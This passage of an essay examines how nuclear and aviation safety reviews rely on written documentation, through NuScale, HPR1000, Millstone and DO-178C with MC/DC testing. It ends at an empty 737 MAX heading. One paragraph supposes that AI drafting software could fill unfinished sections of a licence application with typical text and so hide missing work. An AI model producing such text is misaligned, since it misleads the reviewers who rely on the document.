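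The assessment followed the structure of a safety case. After a preparatory step, inspectors examined the main claims about the design, then the arguments for them, and finally the evidence. The last step took 23 months and more than 40 specialist inspectors. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) gives the main figures:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Documents submitted in the last step | over 3,400 |
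| Technical meetings over the whole assessment | over 900 |
| Regulatory queries | 1,681 |
| Regulatory observations | 56 |
| Design modifications | 95 |
| Findings left for the future operator | 243 |

Inspectors read a sample of the 3,400 documents. When they see a potential shortfall and want the company to do new work, they raise a regulatory observation, which is more serious than a query. ONR can also declare a regulatory issue, for a shortfall serious enough to prevent approval, but it never did so for this reactor.

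Early in the last step, ONR carried out what it called a health check of the whole safety case, across all 21 technical disciplines. The company responded with an improvement plan and hired British contractors to make it easier to trace each claim through its argument to the evidence. The contractors could help even though they had not designed the reactor, because much of the problem was how the documents fitted together rather than missing knowledge that only the designers had.

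Some of the 95 modifications followed a review of hazards to the plant's most critical components. The company turned about 300 valves to face another way and added restraints to stop broken pipes from whipping about. It also replaced fibrous insulation in the containment with metal, since torn fibres can clog the filters of the emergency cooling system. Other changes reflected British policy. The Chinese reference design had no suitable facility for storing spent fuel for decades, because China manages its spent fuel differently, so the company added a dry store. This adapted the plant to Britain rather than correcting an oversight by its designers.

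ONR passed 243 matters to whoever eventually builds and runs the plant, because resolving them depends on the site, the operator's choices, construction, or more detailed design than ONR can reasonably expect at this stage. They include significant shortfalls, measured against the highest safety class, in how a digital control platform's makers had developed it. The company drew up a programme to fix these shortfalls, and the future operator must see that it is carried out. The analysis of human error also failed to take proper account of how plausible mistakes would affect workload and task timing. ONR accepted the analysis for the time being because the company had tested how much the results would change under different assumptions.

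The pandemic made the last step an unplanned test of remote review, with all 656 technical meetings and the inspections held online. ONR concluded that the assessment was still complete and meaningful. It was judging its own work and had no comparison group, but its inspectors did find plenty to question remotely.

### Why the information was missing

The clearest cases in both reviews involve knowledge that the builders did not yet have. NuScale could not have filed the results of valve tests it hadn't run, and many of the 243 British findings cannot be resolved until a site or supplier is chosen or the design is finished. More frankness could have made these gaps easier to see, though it would not have filled them. The NRC now recommends that applicants start by listing every part of the design they are still testing, analysing or likely to change. Such a list takes little effort to write,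 and reviewers could use it to see which parts of an application they should not yet rely on.

The builders left out the heat exchanger figures because nobody had asked for them. Roughly the same is true of the broken links between claims and evidence in the British safety case. In both cases, the builders had the answers and could write them down once a reviewer asked.

Neither regulator reports that a company hid anything. This is weak evidence of honesty, because successful concealment would leave no trace in these records. Companies face a deterrent in the US, where many licensing submissions are made under oath and a false statement can lead to legal action. NuScale's reports come in two versions, and the public one omits whatever the company regards as commercially secret, so outside critics may be unable to review parts of the design that the NRC's staff can.

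Knowledge that is hard to put into words has left almost no trace either, as one would expect in a file of written questions and answers. Some of it may have passed between people in the 900 British meetings or in NuScale's audits. The Nuclear Energy Institute thought that audits sped up reviews because people settled matters faster face to face than by letter. ONR encourages designers to involve future operators early so that the designers can start passing on what they know about the design. Both views are consistent with some of this knowledge being tacit, but people also talk simply because it is faster than writing.

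Some of the fiercest disputes were about how to apply rules rather than about missing information. NuScale and the staff disagreed over how to apply the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one component fails, to the block valve. NuScale took the matter to the commissioners, who told the staff to consider the actual risk where applying such rules strictly was unnecessary for safety. This resembles Naur's point about programmers, because both sides had the file but disagreed about whether a principle applied to the case.

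A count of queries can't separate these causes, and it is a particularly poor measure of tacit knowledge. The US EPR drew 15 times as many questions as the System 80+, but that doesn't mean its designers had 15 times as much of it. The count also depends heavily on procedure. A four-month audit of NuScale's risk assessment left only 61 formal questions on that chapter. *Response to the NuScale Design Certification Application Lessons Learned Report* (Shams and Smith, 2022) records that, for a later test reactor from the company Kairos, the staff resolved over 400 questions through audits and requests for confirmation, which reduced the need for formal queries.

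A query also records only what a reviewer suspected. ONR warns that its queries do not necessarily indicate a shortfall, and the Nuclear Energy Institute complained of queries whose answers were already in the FSAR. A gap that no reviewer suspects is worse for safety and is not counted. A design whose builders relied on much unspoken skill might attract very few queries if the reviewers took the same things for granted as the builders did.

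### Reviews since NuScale's first approval

NuScale later applied for approval of a more powerful version, the US460, which has up to six modules that each generate about 77 megawatts of electricity. This time the NRC examined a draft of the application before NuScale filed it. NuScale delivered the last part around the start of 2023, and the NRC accepted the application for review seven months later, on 31 July. It approved the design in May 2025, only 22 months after accepting the application.

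The staff had also changed how they divided their attention among the plant's equipment. According to the NRC's *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*, they sorted it into four levels, based on whether it had a formal safety role and whether its failure would add much to the risk. They reviewed equipment at the top level most rigorously, and for equipment at the bottom they mainly checked that a failure would not disable anything important.

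This should prevent many tritium questions. It also makes the sorting more important, and the sorting began with NuScale's preliminary results, which the staff then assessed. If the company and the reviewers both underrate a system, few people will look at it again. The boron problem is a warning because it arose from how emergency cooling moved the water, not from a failed component.

The NRC's Part 53 rule of 2026 goes further in the same direction by giving applicants an alternative set of requirements, for reactors of any type, that puts more weight on estimates of risk. Under one option the NRC described in 2022, the applicant's risk assessment would have a leading role in choosing which accidents the safety report must cover. This can avoid long arguments about extremely unlikely events. But a risk assessment can assign probabilities only to accidents that somebody has thought of, so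 reviewers need to look for missing accidents as well as check the numbers for those listed.

Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes a 553-page proposal that would rewrite much of the licensing process. Reviews have meanwhile become more selective. The advisory committee looked only at the unique, novel and noteworthy topics when it reviewed four gas-cooled reactors planned for Long Mott in Texas. The NRC staff completed their *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) of the reactors in October 2026. Because the application was for a construction permit, the staff had to judge a preliminary design and find reasonable assurance that the final design would conform to its design basis. Much of what a certification review would require can wait until the operating licence.

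Companies and laboratories have also begun using AI to write the documents. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's software to help draft the engineering and safety analysis reports that go into licence applications. The NRC also uses AI in its reviews. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said that the technology was shortening reviews while the agency tested how far automated tools could improve its work (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). An application must be complete and accurate in all material respects, whether or not AI helped write it.

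Drafting software might help most with information that engineers leave out because it seems obvious to them. It could compare a new FSAR with thousands of past reviewer queries and point out, for example, that reviewers usually want the heat exchanger's dimensions. It can't supply the results of a valve test that nobody has run. It might also fill an unfinished section with text typical of approved applications, making it harder for reviewers to notice that the underlying work is missing.

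## Millstone and the drift between plant and safety report

A reactor can run for decades after reviewers approve its FSAR. Meanwhile, the operating company replaces equipment and changes procedures, and the people who remember the original reasons retire. The FSAR stays accurate only if somebody keeps correcting it. At Millstone, a site with three reactors in Connecticut, nobody did this properly, and the operators of Unit 1 spent years moving hot fuel sooner than the FSAR allowed.

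### Moving fuel too soon

To refuel a reactor, operators shut it down and move used fuel under water into a storage pool. They can move only the fuel they are replacing, or empty the whole core and later put back the fuel they are keeping. Most US plants in the 1990s emptied the whole core. The NRC thought this could improve safety because it reduced the hazard to people working around the reactor vessel.

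Used fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. The heat falls steeply at first and then more slowly. By a common textbook approximation, a core that has run for a year at 2,000 megawatts still gives off about 5 megawatts 150 hours after shutdown, and about 4 megawatts after 250 hours. If fuel is moved to the pool too early, it may give off more heat than the pool's heat exchangers can remove and warm the pool past its design limit, which at Unit 1 was 150°F (66°C).

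The Unit 1 FSAR covered two cases. Normally, operators would move about a third of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's heat exchangers could cope alone. In the abnormal case they would move the full core after 250 hours, with the reactor's shutdown cooling system helping to cool the pool. What the operators actually did is set out in the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999). Between 1974 and 1991 they started unloading the full core before 250 hours in ten refuelling outages, and before even 150 hours in seven of those. The company did no analysis to show that the pool could take the extra heat. (An early start presumably shortened the outage, and a reactor earns nothing while it is shut.)

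The pool never exceeded its temperature limit. But in most of these outages it received more heat than its own heat exchangers could remove, so it depended on the shutdown cooling system. From 1980 to 1991 the operators connected the two systems without a written procedure.

In 1988 the company asked the NRC for permission to store more fuel in the pool. Its application analysed the two cases in the FSAR and described the waiting times as conservative assumptions. Eight days before applying, the company had told NRC staff at a meeting that it routinely unloaded the full core, but the application did not indicate how early unloading began. Nobody who prepared or reviewed the application asked whether the cases matched actual practice. The NRC could not tell whether the application's authors had known of the mismatch and kept quiet or had never noticed it. The company's 1993 report, filed after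 the problem had come to light, described a hypothetical unloading that began at 150 hours and omitted the dates of at least seven actual unloadings that had begun sooner.

Unlike the warrant in the boiler example, the assumption at Millstone was written down, and anyone could read the figures of 150 and 250 hours in the FSAR. A reviewer could have found the violation by comparing the FSAR with a log of when the fuel had moved, without any knowledge of reactor design. But a reviewer who had only the FSAR would have found its arithmetic consistent and had no reason to ask for the log.

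### How the FSAR went wrong

In its own analysis, the company identified three root causes, which Thompson (1997) reported to the NRC's commissioners in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2*. The FSAR contained errors and omissions. The procedure for updating the FSAR would not have kept it accurate even if staff had followed the procedure precisely. And staff did not fully understand how the licensing documents related to the design documents.

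That last weakness mattered because US rules at the time let an operating company alter a plant or procedure described in the FSAR without asking the NRC. The company first had to show in a written evaluation that the change raised no new safety question. An error in the FSAR could make this evaluation wrong. An engineer who did not realise that starting to unload early was a departure from the FSAR would not make the evaluation at all.

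Sometimes the plant didn't match a correct design. When the company refitted the pool's storage racks in 1978 and 1988, the design called for half-inch holes in a return pipe. Such holes let in air, so that a broken pipe can't siphon water out of the pool. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997), the company failed to include the holes in its work instructions. The pool's cooling system ran without them until 1995.

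People inside the company had recognised many of Millstone's problems. The NRC found that internal audits generally identified weaknesses well, but that managers responded slowly or incompletely. Some employees who raised concerns, including about the design, suffered discrimination, and the NRC had penalised the company for this three times since 1993. This counts against the view that safety work is best left to the people who know the plant, because those people found faults but could not make their managers fix them.

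The NRC fined the company $2.1 million and required independent oversight of its corrections. All three reactors stayed shut for about two years, and Unit 1 never reopened. The NRC's inspector general questioned how far the agency relied on information from the companies it regulated.

### The 1996 surveys

To find out whether Millstone was unusual, the NRC (1996) first compared refuelling practice at the country's 110 reactors with their licensing documents. Fifteen reactors at nine sites, including Millstone 1, might have unloaded fuel in ways their documents did not allow. The FSARs for 18 reactors lacked recent licensing information, although it was on record elsewhere. Procedures at a number of plants also did too little to ensure that operators waited the required time.

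In a broader survey between January and April 1996, inspectors checked selected passages of plants' FSARs against the plants themselves during routine work. Taylor (1996), in *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements*, reported 219 discrepancies in 130 inspection reports from 70 sites. Roughly a third each concerned plant design, procedures, and editorial or administrative faults in the FSAR. About 85% were minor. Eight had led or would lead to escalated enforcement, the NRC's term for its more serious sanctions. Seven had some potential significance for risk, mostly because a single cause, such as a flood or escaping steam, might disable both a safety system and its backup.

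Inspectors found discrepancies between the plant and its safety report at more than 85% of plants and in about two-thirds of inspections. The true number must have been much higher than the 219 they found, since one company that checked its own FSAR extensively found several hundred minor discrepancies at a single plant.

The drift was also rarely dangerous. Only about 3% of the discrepancies had any potential risk significance, and about 20 of the 219 might require a change to the plant. Taylor concluded that few were significant. His staff had judged the risk from summaries, without detailed calculations, but they had checked that ordinary enforcement was already dealing with the worst cases.

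Both lessons seem right. An outsider could rely on most of what an FSAR contained, but could not tell from the text which few statements were dangerously wrong. Even a visit did not guarantee a correction. At one plant, workers had installed ventilation dampers backwards, and the company and the NRC followed up so slowly that the dampers stayed that way for about four years.

### What lies outside the FSAR

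The survey may also have examined the wrong document. Taylor warned that even at the newest plants the FSAR was only a small part of the information in the design bases. A complete record would include the regulations and industry codes the designers followed, and their computer codes, calculations, analyses and engineering studies. Checking the FSAR therefore did not "get at the heart" of the design bases. The NRC found much more serious faults in the calculations and modifications at some sites, including Millstone.

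If an FSAR specifies a wait of 250 hours, for example, a reader can check whether operators wait that long. But only the calculation behind the number can show what would happen at 200 hours or with warmer cooling water. An engineer who wants to change the procedure needs that calculation, as does a reviewer who wants to judge whether 250 hours was sensible.

Some design bases were hard to find. The rule on updating FSARs had not led companies to add new design bases consistently, so parts of the record were scattered across years of correspondence. Thompson admitted that both the NRC and some companies had trouble retrieving licensing information, which hampered the agency's independent checks. The NRC wrote to every power plant licensee to ask why it was confident that its plants matched their design bases. It also began special inspections by its own engineers and design specialists from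 outside engineering firms. It budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 of these inspections, so it could not have covered all 70 or so sites quickly.

### Rebuilding lost design bases

Operating companies sometimes discover that they no longer know why part of a plant is the way it is. They then have to reconstruct its design bases from old records, calculations and inspections of the equipment. *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why this happens. Few owners built their plants alone, so much of the knowledge remained with suppliers. Some suppliers treat their methods as trade secrets, and others have gone out of business.

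One of the guide's examples concerns replacement switchgear for an emergency cooling system. The buyers specified its form, fit and function, but not the timing of the original parts. The time needed to switch to emergency power rose from 100 to over 140 milliseconds, and the equipment failed its start-up test. The supplier could have matched the old timing on special order, but nobody had asked for it, even though operating records showed earlier trouble with switching times.

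Reconstructing a plant's design bases can cost more than the plant is worth. An IAEA guide reports that restoring them for every system almost always proved too expensive, and that plants needing this much work closed. In most of these cases, the regulator had withdrawn the operating licence because the design bases were lost. The guide advises companies to choose a limited set of systems to reconstruct, because trying to reconstruct them all will probably fail.

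The Swedish plant Forsmark did manage a large reconstruction between 1995 and 1999. In 1992 a safety valve opened by mistake at Barsebäck, another Swedish plant, and torn insulation clogged the strainers of its emergency cooling system. Barsebäck's safety analysis had covered loose insulation but treated it as harmless to the safety systems. Forsmark's engineers found similar problems in their own analysis and wondered what else was wrong.

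Forsmark asked the reactor's original supplier to write reports explaining how the plant was designed and why. Plant staff checked these reports against the equipment, and engineers from both organisations met to discuss the comments. One aim was to pass the knowledge on to younger engineers. This was a favourable case because the supplier still existed and could help. Even so, the plant began to use the documents as intended only years after the project had ended.

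### The design authority

Nuclear regulators now want operating companies to prevent such losses by keeping a group of people who understand the design. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* quotes the IAEA's requirement for "a formally designated entity responsible for the safety of the plant design" within each operating organisation. The IAEA's advisers called this entity the "design authority" in *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003). According to a presentation to INCOSE, a systems engineering society, the design authority's duties under that report include reviewing design changes, preserving and expanding the design knowledge, and recovering any that the company loses.

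British inspectors have more detailed expectations. Under ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the group must be independent of the people who run the plant and have a reporting line to the company's board. It must be able to reject design changes and to recommend that the plant stop operating. Inspectors should also check that the company captures key individuals' informal knowledge and plans for their successors.

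Under the ONR guide, the design authority must have "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is", meaning its design rationale. It must also know the research behind the design and every assumption, including those about how people will operate the plant. It must be able to reproduce the design calculations if necessary, so keeping them on file isn't enough.

These requirements imply that even a complete and current set of documents is not enough without people who can use it, which is close to Naur's view of programs. But British regulators still expect up-to-date drawings and records, and their wish to capture informal knowledge implies that people can write some of it down. In *Design Safety Assurance* (2023), ONR similarly considers hazard studies based on documents alone to be of limited benefit and recommends adding real or virtual walks through the plant.

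A design authority might have helped at Millstone. It could have taken concerns that managers were ignoring directly to the board, and its duty to compare the plant's performance with the safety case could have exposed the early unloading. But it would also have depended on the operators to report changes in how they worked, and they may not have thought of unloading early as a change. ONR's guidance describes good practice and gives no evidence that plants with a design authority drift less from their safety cases.

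The operating company may not hold the deepest knowledge either, because it often bought its reactor from another firm. ONR allows it to rely on outside "responsible designers", usually including the original supplier, and expects a contract with them to normally provide the ability to reproduce calculations. The company must still understand their work well enough to judge it, and must plan for them going out of business. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach*, an industry task force argued that making every utility the design authority for its own plant could be impractical and expensive. That objection is strongest for a small utility with a single imported reactor, which would have to pay for years to keep expertise it rarely used.

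## DO-178C: the records it requires and the reasons it omits

Nuclear regulators expect someone at the operating company to know why the plant is designed as it is. For aircraft software, regulators mostly check that the makers followed a careful process and kept records of it. DO-178C sets out that process. A joint committee of two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, finished it in 2011 after more than six years of meetings, updating DO-178B from 1992.

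The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require companies to use DO-178C. Its 2017 circular for applicants, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, describes the standard as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. However, Holloway wrote in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that compliance with the earlier DO-178B had for about two decades been the primary means of getting software approved for commercial airplanes.

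### Levels, objectives and records

Engineers first work out what could happen if each function failed, in a separate safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems. The worst outcome determines the level of the software that implements that function. The table uses Holloway's counts of the objectives. Its last column shows how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code, following Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*.

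| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft can't continue safe flight and landing | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous: for example, a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 63 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |
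| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

An objective is a result the applicant must show, for example that the software's requirements comply with the requirements for the whole system. At the higher levels, someone independent of the developers must do many of the checks. DO-178C describes activities for reaching each objective, but applicants may substitute others if the regulator agrees.

Under DO-178C, the developers write five plans, which cover certification, development, verification, configuration management (keeping track of versions) and quality assurance. They then write requirements, a design description and the source code. The testers record their test cases, procedures and results, and other staff log problems and changes. At the end, the company writes an accomplishment summary that compares the finished work with the plans.

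Trace data link these records. Suppose an aircraft needs a system to put out fires in its cargo hold. A high-level software requirement might be to release gas when both smoke detectors report smoke, or when a pilot presses a switch. Low-level requirements specify the signals and timing, and a programmer turns them into code. A reviewer can use the trace data to find the requirement that a line of code serves, which gives part of the reason for the line, or to find the test that checked a requirement. The trace data go back only as far as the system requirements, and DO-178C does not cover the reasons for those.

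Software designers also add requirements of their own. They might decide that a smoke signal must last half a second before the software acts on it, although no system requirement mentions a delay. Under DO-178C, this is a derived requirement. For this one class of decisions, the standard requires designers to explain their reasons. They must also send the requirement to the safety engineers, who consider whether the delay could be dangerous.

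The company has to send the regulator only three of these records: the certification plan, an index identifying the exact version of the software, and the accomplishment summary. It keeps the rest and, under the FAA circular, should make any of it available on request. FAA staff, like the NRC staff during NuScale's audits, can therefore see far more than the company submits. They delegate much of the checking to engineers who work for the companies.

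### Four tests instead of eight

At Level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false item, and a decision is a combination of conditions that determines what the program does next. The cargo system's decision is "(A and B) or C", where A is true when the first detector reports smoke, B when the second does, and C when a pilot is pressing the switch.

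Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: first detector | B: second detector | C: pilot's switch | Does the gas come out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in the first detector and give different results, so the first detector can affect the outcome on its own. TTF and TFF show this for the second detector, and TFF and TFT show it for the switch. Course material from TU Delft shows how to find such pairs by flipping one condition in each row of the full table and keeping the pairs with different outcomes. TTT and FTT can't be used to test the first detector, because the pilot's switch releases the gas in both.

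Level B is less demanding and would need only two tests, TTT and FFF, to make the decision come out both true and false. A program that wrongly waited for both detectors and the pilot would pass these tests but fail TTF, the first of the four tests above.

MC/DC began as a compromise because, according to Holloway, the committee behind DO-178B wanted Level A applicants to explore all of a program's logic but recognised that this was impractical. Testing every combination of ten conditions takes 1,024 tests, whereas MC/DC may need only 11. The method came from hardware testing, and three aircraft programmes had already applied it to software. The official rationale gives much less explanation for the lower levels, only that the committee deemed statement coverage satisfactory for Level C and decision coverage sufficient for Level B.

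The tests have to come from the requirements. Engineers run them and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If no test shows the second detector making a difference, a test or a requirement may be missing, or a programmer may have added code that no requirement calls for. Holloway insists that this is an analysis of how thorough the tests were, and that people who say "MC/DC testing" are using the term loosely or don't understand it.

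An outsider can check a coverage claim fairly easily. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives five steps that allow a regulator to assess the claim without a software tool. The regulator doesn't need to know about aircraft to see that TTF and FTF differ in one place and give different results.

The coverage record proves that each condition can affect the outcome, but not that the decision is right. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)". This program gives the correct answer in all four tests, which also satisfy MC/DC for it. But the pilot's switch now works only if the first detector is reporting smoke, so if that detector were broken, the crew could not release the gas. The tests miss this because the pilot presses the switch in only one of them, when the first detector has already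 gone off.

A good tester would probably also try the switch with both detectors silent. DO-178C separately requires the tests to cover the requirements, and the requirement for the switch would suggest this test. But a reviewer who looked only at the coverage figure would see 100% for either program.

The record also leaves out why each condition is there. Perhaps dust often sets off a single detector, so the designers required two. A reviewer who knew this would ask whether dust could set off both at once, and an engineer fitting better detectors later would need to know it too. Coverage analysis also can't reveal a condition nobody thought of. If the gas is dangerous to breathe, the software should perhaps check that no loaders are in the hold, but if that check is missing from both the requirements and the code, the analysis won't show a gap.

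### What an objective is for

The standard also often omits the reasons for its own objectives, which makes the objectives hard to change safely. Under DO-178B, an applicant could use a different method if it satisfied the "intent" of an objective. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, pointed out that the intent of most objectives was not written down. He found three plausible intents for MC/DC alone.

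The obvious purpose of MC/DC is thorough testing. It also forces the company to write detailed requirements, because tests based on a vague requirement such as "put out fires" would never exercise each detector separately. And it exposes code that no requirement-based test can reach but that might still run in circumstances the requirements did not anticipate. An applicant who replaced the tests with a mathematical proof might satisfy the first purpose and lose the other two without anybody noticing.

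There is a larger gap in the reasoning about levels. Regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby gives one derivation of this figure. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, there are 100 such failures to prevent. For none of them to be likely in the fleet's lifetime, each must be rarer than one in a billion hours. (Some modern types number in the thousands and fly more hours, so the figure is less strict than it was.)

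DO-178B's objectives, however, concern whether software is correct, and the higher levels mostly require more evidence of correctness. The standard doesn't explain how more evidence of this kind leads to a lower failure rate. Rushby proposed a way to connect the two, based on work by other researchers. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, so

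P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Following the standard more rigorously should reduce the first factor, and testing can put a limit on the second. Rushby thought that recent aircraft software might fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. He also thought it plausible that tests of the complete aircraft already kept the second factor below one in 1,000. On these figures, Level A would leave a chance of about one in 10,000 that the software was imperfect. The numbers are rough guesses, and Rushby acknowledged that he had simplified the mathematics, but a reader can dispute each factor, which isn't possible with a list of objectives.

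### Explicate '78

In 2012 NASA and the FAA agreed to reconstruct the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) present the result as diagrams that link the records to claims about safety. They kept as close as possible to the standard's wording and did not invent reasons where neither DO-178C nor its companion volume of explanations gave any.

The main argument at Level D is that the software is acceptably safe because its high-level requirements properly develop the system requirements and the finished code satisfies those high-level requirements. Neither premise mentions safety, so the argument works only if the system requirements already include everything needed to make the software acceptably safe. Holloway and Graydon thought that some critics of DO-178C seemed totally unaware of this assumption.

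Most objectives support confidence in the argument or set its context. In an early classification, Holloway assigned 21 of the 71 Level A objectives to the main argument, 36 to confidence in that argument, and 14 to context. Statement coverage, for example, supports confidence, because a program can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its lines. In the final version, everything that Level A adds to Level B concerns confidence.

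The standard therefore relies heavily on work done outside it. If the safety engineers wrongly assign Level D to software that could bring down an aircraft, its developers can meet all 26 objectives for that level and still miss errors that the Level A checks might have caught. If the system requirements overlook a hazard, the developers may implement them perfectly and still leave the hazard in place. Holloway and Graydon warned that DO-178C alone would not be enough for industries in which software developers write their own requirements.

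The argument also assumes that the records are unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable, the six qualities DO-178C says they should have. Holloway and Graydon had to assume these qualities because no objective directly requires the applicant to show that the software's requirements are complete or modifiable. Completeness matters a great deal to an outsider trying to find what is missing. Holloway and Graydon suspected that some assessors ask for proof of the six qualities and others don't, which may be one reason companies report such different amounts of effort to gain approval.

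Many of the warrants give no reasons. At Level D, an applicant must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, can be traced to them, and are accurate and consistent. (DO-178C does not define "accurate".) At Level C, the applicant must also show that the requirements are verifiable, that they follow the company's standards, and that the algorithms are accurate. Neither DO-178C nor its companion explains why the shorter list is enough at Level D but not at Level C. The warrant in each diagram is only an assertion that the listed checks are sufficient.

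Holloway and Graydon concluded that warrants are "difficult, perhaps often impossible, to discern after the fact". Their rule against guessing meant leaving a warrant empty wherever the text gave no reason, so their diagrams can show only that nobody wrote the reasons down. The committee's attempt to produce a comprehensive rationale for DO-178C is better evidence that more was missing than documentation. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed on few of the specific reasons, and on even fewer of the reasons for assigning an objective to a particular level.

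This does not fit any of the four gaps well. The members could state their reasons, since they argued about them, and there is no sign that they were hiding anything, but they had no single set of reasons to record. They could still have published the competing reasons for each objective, as Rushby did for MC/DC, and readers would then have known what they might lose by changing that objective. The companion volume contains a brief rationale and is the source of the account of how MC/DC began.

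Holloway and Graydon could not judge in the abstract whether the supporting checks were adequate, because that depends on what a project's requirements and test results contain. They took this as support for the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. Another reason for the practice, according to Rushby, is that many hazards arise when supposedly separate systems unexpectedly affect one another.

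### Prescriptive standards and safety cases

DO-178C fixes the objectives that companies must meet but gives them freedom to choose their development methods. Holloway noted that the extent of this freedom may surprise people who know the standard only through academics' criticisms. Many people regard DO-178C as a typical prescriptive standard, one that tells companies what to do. It doesn't require an argument that meeting its objectives makes a particular product safe, and this is the part of the criticism that matters for reviewers.

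In Rushby's account, a standard contains the experience of an entire industry. Aircraft companies and regulators help to write it, in meetings open to the public, and it sets a minimum quality for everybody's work. People writing a safety case may have no such collective support. But a standard applies the same objectives to every product, so it can require too much work in one area and too little in another. Without an explicit argument, reviewers may not notice where it requires too little, because the applicant only has to show that the evidence meets the standard. A safety case can focus on whatever is unusual about a system, but reviewers must then judge an argument that nobody has tested before.

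Defenders of DO-178 point to its safety record. In the early 2010s, Holloway wrote that no one had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Software had also prevented many deaths, because a warning system that depends on it had nearly eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had once caused half of all aviation fatalities. Holloway and Rushby both made these points before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the flight-control software MCAS played a central part.

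The safety record is strong evidence that the industry was doing something right, but weaker evidence that the documents were responsible. Rushby lists several other possible causes. Investigators study every accident, and later standards reflect what they learn. Aircraft designs change slowly and resemble one another. Few companies make the software, most have long experience and a culture of safety, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus worked closely with their suppliers. He worried that companies were outsourcing software to places without that culture and supervising the work less closely. If the safety came partly from unwritten habits, new suppliers could produce all the required records and still make less safe software.

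The causes of known failures give the standard some support. Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. This is roughly what one would expect if DO-178B were good at ensuring that code met its requirements and the weak point were the requirements themselves. But companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a flaw only when it causes an incident. They can't tell which objectives caught errors before they reached an aircraft and which were a waste of time.

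Holloway accepted that without knowing why the standard had worked, nobody could predict well whether it would keep working. The FAA also relies partly on past performance. It allows a company to develop new software with its old DO-178B processes if, among other conditions, they have no known deficiencies and have already produced approved software at the same level or higher. Relying on past performance is sensible for a familiar kind of product, but riskier when the product changes in a way that undermines the unstated reasons for the old process.

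Standards and safety cases can be combined. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticised both people who trust compliance alone and people who write assurance cases while ignoring the knowledge in standards. Rushby wanted to keep the standard and add a full argument that its evidence supports its safety goals. That argument would help reviewers only if somebody could supply the missing reasons. The committee's experience suggests that this is easier to do while writing a standard than decades later.

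### Overarching properties and machine learning

The FAA has worked on an alternative that makes applicants supply more of the argument. In 2018, Holloway and Graydon reported that the agency was developing a minimal set of "overarching properties" as the basis for an optional route to approval, and that Explicate '78 had contributed to the first draft. The work led to three properties: intent, meaning that the specified behaviour is what people want; correctness, meaning that the product behaves as specified; and innocuity, meaning that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm.

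For the cargo system, an argument about intent would have to explain why it is right to release the gas when both detectors report smoke. It should therefore show why two detectors are required, which the coverage record omits. The applicant would also have to justify the choice of evidence instead of relying on a committee's list. Reviewers would have more to examine, but they would also have to use more judgement.

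DO-178C is still an accepted route in 2026, and the FAA lists its 2017 circular as active. The overarching properties can therefore be at most an alternative to DO-178C.

Machine learning creates a different problem by breaking the trail from requirements to code. A neural network that recognises runways in camera images depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers usually can't say which of them satisfy a given requirement. The code that multiplies these numbers is short and contains few decisions, so a handful of images might achieve full MC/DC while revealing almost nothing about when the network mistakes a road for a runway.

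A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, has been working on this since 2019. It first examined, in SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, how and why existing standards could not be relied on for artificial intelligence. It is now writing a standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning.

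The standard, ED-324, is late. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) said they hoped to publish the final version in June 2026, but the committee's web page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is also revising its concept paper on AI and took comments on a proposed third issue until August 2026.

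The committee also plans a separate volume of supporting information for ED-324, with a target date of June 2027. It published its brief rationale for DO-178C in the equivalent volume. If the new volume serves the same purpose, companies may again receive the objectives before the reasons for them.

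## The Boeing 737 MAX and regulators' reliance on company engineers

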